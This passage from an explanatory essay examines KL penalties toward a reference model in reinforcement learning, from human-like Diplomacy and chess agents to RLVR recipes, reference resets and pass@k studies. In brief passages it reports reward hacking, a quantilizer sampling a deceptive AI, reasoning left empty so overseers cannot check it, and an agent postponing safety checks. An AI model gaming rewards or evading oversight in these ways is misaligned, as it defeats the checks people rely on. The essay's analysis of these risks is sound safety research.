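| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
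| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

A moderate penalty made the programs more human-like than imitation alone, and a weak one made them less human-like. Stronger chess players were easiest to predict with a weaker penalty, perhaps because they plan further ahead. Search helped even more when a model had to predict players rated above those it had learned from. Up to a point, then, search changes a policy much as practice changes people.

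Jacob and colleagues also ran 1,000 games at each setting between the program with search and the same model without it. Most settings made the program both stronger and better at predicting human moves, and some of these won more than 90 percent of their games. A 90 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. Since the strongest Maia model started hundreds of points below its human players, search may have done little more than close that gap. The researchers did not test the programs against people, so the chess and Go results show that human-like play can be much stronger than imitation, but not that it can be superhuman.

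### Human-like play in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. Players therefore need allies, though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. According to Jacob and colleagues, the self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation.

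For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues used reverse KL, as in language model training. Their agent sampled up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitation model and estimated the outcome of each combination. It then computed a strategy for each player that maximized that player's expected score minus β times the divergence from the imitation model. A player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so seven equally strong players would each average 14.3 percent.

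With β at 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much as that model against six copies of it. A milder penalty, with β at 0.001, made the agent both stronger and more human-like than a search without a penalty. It scored about 5 percent more and was about 6 percent better at predicting people.

The "mild" penalty is very weak. If one action has an expected score one percentage point higher than another, a β of 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 1.1, and a β of 0.001 multiplies it by 22,000. But limiting the agent to a list of 30 actions sampled from the imitation model also kept it close to human play, even without a penalty. An action that the imitation model chooses one time in 10,000 would appear in only 0.3 percent of such lists.

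*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined this kind of search with self-play. It introduced two versions of an agent called Diplodocus, which models the players as a mixture of types with different values of β. In training, Diplodocus-High used values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1. In matches, both versions modelled players as having values between 0.0001 and 0.1. They chose their own actions with β at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when they used a higher value to get more varied and human-like openings.

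At a KL weight of 0.0001, an advantage of one percentage point multiplies the ratio of two actions' probabilities by e^100, so Diplodocus comes close to maximizing its score among the actions it considers. The human data mostly helps it predict what others will do and how a position will turn out. In the safety argument, by contrast, the reference model is supposed to restrain the agent itself.

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games against 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The table also includes scores from separate games among a varied set of AI agents. The ranks are by Elo among the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games.

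| Agent | Use of human data | Score among AI agents | Score against people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout training | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to beat the imitation model | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The person ranked second averaged 25 percent over 13 games. The standard errors were 4 points for both versions of Diplodocus and 6 for that person, so Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level. Two people had higher averages than either version, but one had played two games and the other one. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

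DNVI started from a model of human play but had no penalty for moving away from it. It did only slightly better than DORA, which trained from scratch, and both moved away from human play during training. Diplodocus-High, which had the penalty throughout training, increased its score and still predicted human play well. In Diplomacy, then, keeping the penalty helped much more than starting from a model of human play.

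Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All of them named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak. The third thought it made some moves that were stronger than a person's but not what one would expect from a person.

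### Why Diplomacy differs from Go

Go is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent, so a program does not need data on how people play. Strong human-like play may be easier to learn from, but a less familiar strategy can win just as many games.

In a game that requires cooperation, an action's value depends on how the other players respond to it. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to follow human conventions about who goes first at a four-way stop. Cars that learned only from one another might settle on a different convention that worked perfectly among themselves but caused collisions with human drivers. Bakhtin and colleagues note that two agents trained separately by the same method can each look very weak when surrounded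 by copies of the other.

For a direct comparison, DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data, but in the seven-player game it plays poorly with anyone except copies of itself. One of the experts noticed that it didn't seem to allow for vindictiveness, and that it repeatedly played as if a neighbour would not attack when the neighbour did. Self-play has also succeeded at six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate, so the number of players does not fully explain DORA's weakness.

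An agent that predicts people well can also take advantage of them. One expert thought Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperating and did well by taking advantage of others' mistakes. The Diplomacy results therefore show that modelling human habits can make an agent stronger, but they give little reason to think the agent will be safe.

### Superhuman results from ordinary actions

A policy can exceed people without using any action people find strange. The simplest way is to reliably choose good actions that people choose only some of the time. The weakest Maia models, when set to favour their most likely moves, appear to play better than the people they learned from. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to "averaging away" mistakes, because players make different mistakes but many find the same good moves.

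A model can become much more reliable than a human expert with little divergence from the expert's behaviour. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an expert gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The expert will complete the job without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts. A policy that always takes the right step diverges from the expert by 0.105 nats per step, or 10.5 nats in total, while one that always takes a wrong step diverges by 2.3 nats per step, or 230 in total. Where people are usually right, the penalty is therefore much smaller for being consistently right than for being consistently wrong. It protects less well where a single mistake is enough to cause a disaster, because getting one chosen step wrong requires only 2.3 nats of divergence.

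A policy can also work faster than people. KL divergence doesn't depend on time, so a model that behaves exactly like a competent programmer has zero divergence even if it does a day's work in a minute. If developers run a thousand copies at once and each has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Someone still has to recognize the solution, and a system that returns only the best of the thousand attempts has a divergence of 5.9 nats.

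Long chains of ordinary steps can also produce something that no individual could. An experienced engineer might have written any line of a large program, but nobody could write the whole program alone in a year. If the engineer gets each step right 99 percent of the time, completing 1,000 steps without an error requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the engineer's behaviour. Such a chain can also end badly, as with the agent that postponed forty safety checks.

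These advantages depend on people knowing the right step at least some of the time. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, a policy that favours common choices will make it too, however quickly it works. Move 37 was valuable because it went against what players had learned.

### Does more power mean more danger?

Adam Jermyn doubts that a model can be made more powerful in this way and stay safe. In the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he considers a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a reference model's outputs. The reference is a language model told that it is a good person with a certain task. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the reference.

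Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes a solution more likely, but it also favours samples in which the model imitates a stranger source. That source might be a capable biologist on the best day of their life, a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. He adds that the method takes a lot of compute, because the number of samples grows exponentially with the bits of selection. Ten bits take about a thousand samples, and twenty take about a million.

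A quantilizer can outperform its reference model with little risk of disaster if the reference succeeds much more often than it causes disaster. Suppose the reference solves a problem one time in a thousand and causes a disaster one time in a billion. If the quantilizer samples from the top thousandth of the reference's outputs (q = 1/1,000), using a score that ranks solutions first, it can solve the problem every time, and its chance of disaster is at most one in a million. That risk may be acceptable. But if the reference solves the problem only one time in a billion, q must also be one in a billion for the quantilizer to solve it every time, and the chance of disaster could then be as high as 100%.

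A KL budget gives a weaker guarantee even for the easier problem. Solving it every time requires a budget of 6.9 nats, and a policy with that budget could instead cause the disaster in more than a third of its outputs. Whether it would do so depends on the reward.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no generative model behind them, not safer than the generative model itself. They expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the danger of unsafe training data. They also suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the sampling.

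Another commenter suggested asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist and training the model on its own outputs, so that the standard for "fairly good" would gradually rise. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work but not very comforting, since a series of small improvements could still lead from the level of an average person to a dangerous model.

Michael Cohen and his co-authors concede in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that any KL limit meant to prevent radically inhuman behaviour, including their own, could restrict what a superhuman system achieves. Their proposal, a pessimistic reference model, offers a route to "decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best possible. Part of this loss is deliberate, since the proposal is meant to keep policies away from near-maximal reward, but they don't estimate how much useful performance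 would also be lost.

### Which tasks allow both

A model can most easily stay close to human behaviour and still exceed it on tasks that people already do well some of the time, and where most failures are slips. Likely examples are checking a long calculation and fixing a familiar kind of software fault, where a policy can exceed people by being more consistent and much faster. The same applies to tasks that depend on cooperation, such as driving in traffic, because unfamiliar behaviour can itself cause failure.

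A model probably can't reach AlphaGo Zero's level at Go while staying close to human play, and the same probably holds for any task whose best methods differ from human ones at most steps. A tight KL limit would rule out much of the improvement on such tasks. When the reward is exact and mistakes are harmless, as in Go, developers can omit the limit.

Developers cannot do that with research that nobody yet knows how to do, if its results are hard to check and mistakes could be serious. A solution may be as improbable under the reference model as a disaster. A KL budget that excludes the disaster will usually exclude the solution too. If developers raise the budget enough to allow the solution, only the reward determines which of the two the policy produces.

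## Are current models still held close to a reference?

Many developers now train their models with little or no KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The change came with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train these models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. Several groups have reported better results without the penalty.

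### The case for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) makes the best-known argument for removing the KL penalty. It presents a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that later studies often use as a baseline. The recipe builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, but it drops GRPO's KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that the penalty suits RLHF, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it started, but is unnecessary for training long reasoning, where the model can diverge a great deal from its initial version.

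This argument holds only if a large divergence is acceptable, and the safety argument is that it is not. The paper also doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. The researchers started from plain GRPO and added five other techniques one at a time, which raised accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 50 percent.

One of the five techniques loosens another restraint, PPO's limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one update. The usual limit is 20 percent, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only about 0.012. The researchers raised the limit to 28 percent to give unlikely tokens more room to grow. After forty updates at the new limit, a token would be about 19,000 times as likely, compared with about 1,500 times under the old one.

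Program-checked rewards are often given as a second reason for dropping the penalty. *DAPO* scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1 to avoid the errors of reward models, but it doesn't present this as grounds for dropping the penalty. Lambert does say that the penalty has a smaller role with verifiable rewards, because they are much less prone to overoptimization.

This is a good reason when only the answer matters, because a program that compares two integers has few errors for a policy to exploit. But such a program rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. And when an agent acts on a computer, a program that tests one result will miss the other effects of the agent's commands.

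### What published recipes do

The table's DeepSeek settings come from *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its Mistral entry relies on *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026), which cites Mistral's report among several describing training that maximizes the reward alone. The entries for 2026 come from Lambert.

| Recipe | Developer | Penalty toward a reference model |
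|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | β = 0.001, with a reference that changes during training |
| *DAPO* (2025) | ByteDance and Tsinghua | None |
| Magistral (2025) | Mistral | None |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Z.ai | None |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | Moonshot AI | None, and no reference model |
| TMax (2026) | Lambert and co-workers | None in the final version |

Even DeepSeek's penalty is very weak. If a correct answer earns one point and β is 0.001, a divergence of 100 nats subtracts a tenth of a point. That divergence is enough for a policy to always produce a behaviour that the reference produces with probability e^−100. Adopting such a behaviour would therefore increase the policy's net reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

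Z.ai removed the KL penalty from GLM-5 so that the model would improve faster in training. TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the recipe leaves it out. The training code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) still comes with a fixed β, the weight of the penalty, of 0.05, but Lambert's example of a healthy run with that code sets β to zero.

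The penalty remains more common where the reward comes from human preferences or another model's judgement. Mittal and colleagues note that such tasks are more open to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting errors in how it is scored. Developers may use both RLVR and RLHF to train the same model. If RLHF comes second and uses the RLVR-trained model as its reference, the penalty does not limit the drift that occurred during RLVR.

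All the recipes in the table come from developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* said in March 2025 that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 both concealed key technical details. None of the recipes comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so they don't show whether the most capable closed models are trained with a penalty, or how strong it is.

### Training without a penalty

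Some models need a KL penalty to train stably. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far the stove is from the sofa. Training easily collapsed when the penalty's weight, β, was zero, but not when it was 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value. The researchers suggest that this may be specific to their kind of problem.

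*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained separately on dialogue and on programming problems. Without a constraint, the reward rose for a while, then dropped suddenly as the divergence from the original model shot up. With a standard KL penalty, the reward levelled off early. The programming reward came from compiling and testing the code, so checking outputs with a program does not prevent collapse by itself.

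Other runs do well without a penalty. Mittal and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with correctness as the only reward. At the last step, the models solved 51.5 and 66.9 percent of 500 test problems, as good as their best earlier checkpoints. One was the Llama model that collapsed in Ma and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain the difference. The tasks and the training algorithms differed, and these studies don't show which of the two mattered.

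A model can also get better at its task while getting worse at others. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, then tested them on new MATH problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common falsehoods. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To estimate confidence, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer. The table gives results for a model with 3 billion parameters. A MATH problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct.

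| Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| GRPO with a skewed penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

The KL penalty halved the improvement in mathematics but prevented nearly all the damage to truthfulness. The pattern held with two other training algorithms and with a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers used only one penalty strength (β), 40 times DeepSeek's, so the results don't show how well a weaker penalty would protect truthfulness.

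Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the way RLVR assigns credit. A checker grades the whole answer, and training applies that grade to every token. Training therefore reinforces flawed steps that preceded a correct answer and discourages sound steps that preceded a wrong one. The second error did more harm. When the researchers trained the model only on its wrong answers, its MATH score fell from 41 to 29 percent without a KL penalty, but only to 40 percent with one. The penalty offsets some of these mistakes because it gives each token a separate signal.

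The skewed penalty in the last row of the table compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference:

ln [ π / ( 0.8π + 0.2ρ ) ]

The skewed penalty can never exceed ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats, for any token. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and the policy always chooses it. The ordinary penalty is then 13.8 nats, and the skewed penalty is 0.22. The skewed penalty still strongly discourages the policy from dropping outputs that are likely under the reference, which seems to be enough to preserve most of the truthfulness and calibration. Developers can therefore keep much of what they value in the penalty while hardly discouraging improbable choices, but the safety argument depends on discouraging those choices.

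### When the pretrained model is a poor anchor

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues studied a failure that occurs later in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using the *DAPO* recipe. Its accuracy on the training questions kept rising, but after about 140 steps its accuracy on the AIME validation problems began to fall. The checker marked both sets by the same standard, so errors in the reward don't explain the decline. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only on the training questions. A reliable checker therefore doesn't rule out this kind of overoptimization.

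The researchers went back to the best checkpoint and resumed training with a KL penalty, using that checkpoint as the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline in accuracy. With β at 1, accuracy neither fell nor improved. They report that performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original pretrained model as the reference, but they give no figures. This would be expected if a penalty toward a weaker model pulls the policy back to that model's weaker answers.

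The paper attributes the penalty's failure to the direction of the divergence. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The policy could keep producing outputs that were likely under the reference while abandoning most of the reference's ways of solving problems, including those that worked on new questions.

The formula for the penalty might have affected this result. For each sampled token, GRPO uses

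ρ/π − ln(ρ/π) − 1

This expression averages to the reverse KL, but its gradient on a fixed set of samples averages to that of the forward KL, which mainly discourages a model from dropping old behaviour. Half the square of ln(ρ/π) gives the gradient of the reverse KL. Huang, Wu and colleagues tried both formulas and found the same dilemma with each. In principle, though, GRPO's version gives the wrong gradient for discouraging new behaviour.

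Their own method drops the penalty. It adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of sampled answers, so that the policy keeps training on solutions it might otherwise lose, and it trains a mixture of the policy and the reference. After 200 more steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 37.1 to 43.0 percent. The researchers used those problems to choose the best checkpoint, so the 2025 problems are a fairer test. Accuracy on those rose from 15.2 to 18.1 percent.

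### Staying close to the sampler

Developers have recently brought back one kind of regularization for a different purpose. During training, one copy of the model generates samples while another learns from them. The two copies often run on different software, and the generating copy may be a few updates behind, so they can give the same token different probabilities. These differences accumulate in long tasks. Lambert reports that TMax's training was stable when tasks took fewer than five turns and became increasingly unstable beyond ten.

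The remedy is to ignore any token whose probability differs too much between the two copies. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization measures the absolute difference, and the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi use their own rules for the same purpose. Lambert regards this as the focus of current work on regularization.

Like PPO's limits on each step, these rules keep the policy close only to a recent version of itself, so they don't limit how far it can move from the pretrained model over a long run.

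### Reference resets

A developer can keep a KL penalty and still let the model drift arbitrarily far from its original reference by periodically replacing that reference with a recent copy of the policy. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use a reference that changes during training and call this standard practice for this family of algorithms. In *ARMOR*, the model reached higher accuracy when the reference was reset every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it was fixed, and the researchers describe a fixed reference as a potential bottleneck.

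Each time developers reset the reference, the penalty starts measuring divergence from a different model. Suppose the pretrained model shows a behaviour one time in a million, and developers cap the divergence at 2.3 nats. With a fixed reference, the policy can show the behaviour at most about 20 percent of the time. If the developers then make this policy the new reference, making the behaviour certain requires only 1.6 nats. Both stages stay within the cap and add up to only 3.9 nats, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the pretrained model. This can happen because KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last.

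Resetting the reference to the current policy also weakens a KL penalty. Under the formula for the best policy, each round of ideal training multiplies an output's probability under the reference by exp(reward/β), so n rounds with resets between them have the same effect as one round with β/n. Ten rounds with β at 0.1 therefore restrain the policy no more than one round with β at 0.01, and with enough rounds the original restraint disappears.

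Ma and colleagues' method uses a moving anchor. They have the original model correct the policy's answers with as few changes as possible, and train the policy to produce the corrected versions. If an answer is already good, the original model should repeat it, which imposes almost no constraint. The policy stayed close to the corrected answers throughout training and did not collapse, but its divergence from the original model kept rising long after that of a policy with a fixed penalty had levelled off.

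Resetting the reference may be a reasonable way to keep a model coherent, and it helps overseers somewhat if each change is small enough to check. But the safety argument relies on the final policy being close to human text, and a reset removes that guarantee. After several resets, developers have to rely on a chain of judgements that each intermediate model was safe to use as a reference.

### Do models stay close without a penalty?

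Removing the penalty would matter less if reinforcement learning stayed near the original model anyway. The main evidence that it does comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. They then measured how much the models had forgotten by testing the language models on general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

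As they improved at the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, the researchers built a smaller experiment in which a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so there were many ways to succeed. Suppose that, given a 4, the network answers "4" half the time, "2" a tenth of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and rewards the even ones, so at first it reinforces "4" five times as often as "2". If the network keeps that ratio until it always answers with an even digit, it diverges from the original by 0.51 nats. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network on whatever labels are provided, and if they are all "2",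 the network ends up 2.3 nats away.

In this experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. Supervised fine-tuning on the labels that required the least divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on the distribution that the model learns, and training a model on its own samples reduces forgetting because it leads to a nearby distribution. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation, a weaker relationship that the researchers attribute to noise in their measurements.

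These results support only part of the safety argument. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the forward KL, from the original model to the trained one, which is well suited to predicting forgetting but hardly rises when a policy occasionally does something very unusual. They also acknowledge that training large language models until they stop improving is too expensive, so their experiments don't show how far a model would move from the original in a much longer run.

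According to Shenfeld and colleagues, a study by Lai and co-workers also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning but attributed it to a different cause, discouraging wrong answers. Tests by Shenfeld's group contradict that explanation, since a method that only reinforced correct samples stayed just as close to the original model.

Luo and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning resists forgetting at all. They note that an earlier study tested a model on datasets two to seven years older than the model itself, which may have been in its pretraining data and would therefore be easy to retain. They instead trained models in sequence on five visual tasks published between May and October 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting on these tasks. Adding GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting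 and made the new tasks harder to learn.

They also derive how much an old skill can change. Let K be the average KL divergence per token, from the old policy to the new one, on prompts from the old task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and answers have at most H tokens, average reward on that task can change by at most

√(H · K / 2)

For answers of 1,000 tokens, a K of 0.0001 nats allows a change of up to 22 percentage points, and a K of 0.002 nats allows a change of any size. Developers would have to measure K on the old prompts, which they may no longer have. The two studies may disagree because a model's divergence on the new task predicts its divergence elsewhere well only if the tasks are similar.

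Token-by-token comparisons are also mixed. The Qwen Pilot Team studied a mathematics model trained without a KL penalty, and at most positions it still made nearly the same predictions as the pretrained model. But the predictions differed at up to 17 percent of positions, or up to 1,700 tokens in a 10,000-token answer, and in the same study far fewer changes were enough to alter the final result.

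### The language of reasoning

A model has the most room to drift from ordinary language in long reasoning, because a checker that reads only the final answer doesn't reward clear prose. *DAPO* reports that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words. It attributes this to the way GRPO averages over each answer, which gives each token in a long answer less weight and so barely penalizes such passages. Giving all tokens equal weight made the growth in length healthier. The paper doesn't report how common the gibberish was or whether any of it helped the model reach its answers.

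Text can also become less varied without becoming strange. In early runs by the same researchers, a model's answers to some questions became nearly identical. Li and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, their model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero during training, while the penalty kept it much higher. The model distributes probability differently among its usual words, and a person could still follow each answer.

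Reasoning can also become uninformative while its form stays correct. Liao and colleagues rewarded their model for describing what it saw in a video before it answered. In some samples, the model produced the required markers with nothing between them, so an overseer could not have checked how it reached its answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some new samples contained more empty markers. Their standard setting included the small KL penalty that had prevented collapse, but it was evidently too weak to prevent empty reasoning.

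## Does reinforcement learning find solutions the pretrained model could not?

Even without a KL penalty, the pretrained model may limit novelty, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model produces during training. If it only makes the pretrained model's existing solutions more frequent, that model still determines what the trained model can do. Researchers have mostly tested this on problems with checkable answers, by comparing models trained with RLVR to the base models they started from.

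### What pass@k can show

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will nearly always fail on a single try, but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a correct one:

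1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers out of 10, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53 percent.

If training only makes rare successes common, the base model should catch up with the trained model as k grows, but it should stay behind if training produces abilities it lacks.

The test cannot show that a base model is unable to solve a problem, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. "Could not" can only mean "too rarely to observe". A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has a 99.7 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts in a test, but will almost certainly succeed within a million. Wu, Xuan and colleagues calculate in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below one in 2,700. After 256 failures,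 the same confidence limit is one in 86. If the base model's success rate is below that limit, a policy that always solves the problem must diverge from the base model by at least 4.5 nats on it, a minimum well within many of the KL budgets discussed earlier.

Large values of k also reward guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed blindly 1,024 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting the right one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 school mathematics problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Programming problems are harder to solve by luck, because a program has to pass a whole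 set of tests.

### Better on one attempt, worse on many

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

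The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. For two AIME problems, the average probability per token was about as high as for the base model's own most likely answers. They conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. But the average can be high even if the base model would almost never produce a crucial step. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a probability of one in a million under the base model raises perplexity, the measure they used,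 by only 1.4 percent.

Wu and colleagues counted a problem as gained if the trained model solved it at least once and the base model never did, and as lost in the opposite case. They gave both models the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 8,192 depending on the benchmark. For the OLMo model in the last row of the table, they used 256.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
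|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of each are due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem is one in n, and we draw two separate sets of n samples from the model, there is a nearly 50% chance that only one set will contain a correct solution. Chance should add about equally to gains and losses, so it can't explain ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could explain the smaller imbalances for Phi-4 and OLMo.

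Solutions written by other models provide further evidence that some losses are real. On AIME problems that the base model solved but the first version of ProRL did not, ProRL gave Claude Sonnet 4's solutions a lower probability than the base model did. It gave them a higher probability than the base model did on problems from an olympiad collection that only ProRL solved.

### How a model loses solutions

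A model can lose solutions to some problems during reinforcement learning because it uses the same network for all of them. Suppose a base model tries a common method 99 percent of the time and an unusual one 1 percent of the time. The common method works on most problems, so training reinforces it, and the unusual method falls from 1 percent of attempts to 0.01 percent. On the few problems that only the unusual method solves, pass@256 drops from 92 percent to 2.5 percent. A KL penalty hardly discourages this, because nearly abandoning the unusual method adds only about 0.01 nats to the divergence.

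*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) offers an account of when such losses occur. RLVR often samples eight answers to each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and a model with that rate is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can then add nothing to pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the model's preferred solutions. By this standard, most training updates can only reduce the range of problems the model solves.

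The calculation treats the estimate as exact. If a problem's true success rate is 0.5 percent, about one in 25 groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer, and pass@256 is only 72 percent, so training on the problem can still help. But the results fit the general account. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

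Yue and colleagues' figures also show losses appearing late in training. On 500 competition problems, their base model's pass@256 was 96.2 percent. It rose to 97.2 percent after 150 training steps, then fell to 95.4 percent after 450. A model that Wu and colleagues trained with the *DAPO* recipe followed the same pattern on two benchmarks, solving more problems than the base model partway through training but fewer by the end. A study that tests only the final model can therefore miss gains that later training reversed.

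### Problems that the base model never solved

NVIDIA's ProRL models, which lost many problems in Wu and colleagues' count, are also a leading example for the view that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Their developers argue that base models keep up only in areas where they were already well trained, and that long reinforcement learning in other areas can add new abilities. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They used a KL penalty with β at 0.0001 and reset the reference model when progress stalled or performance fell. The model's scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

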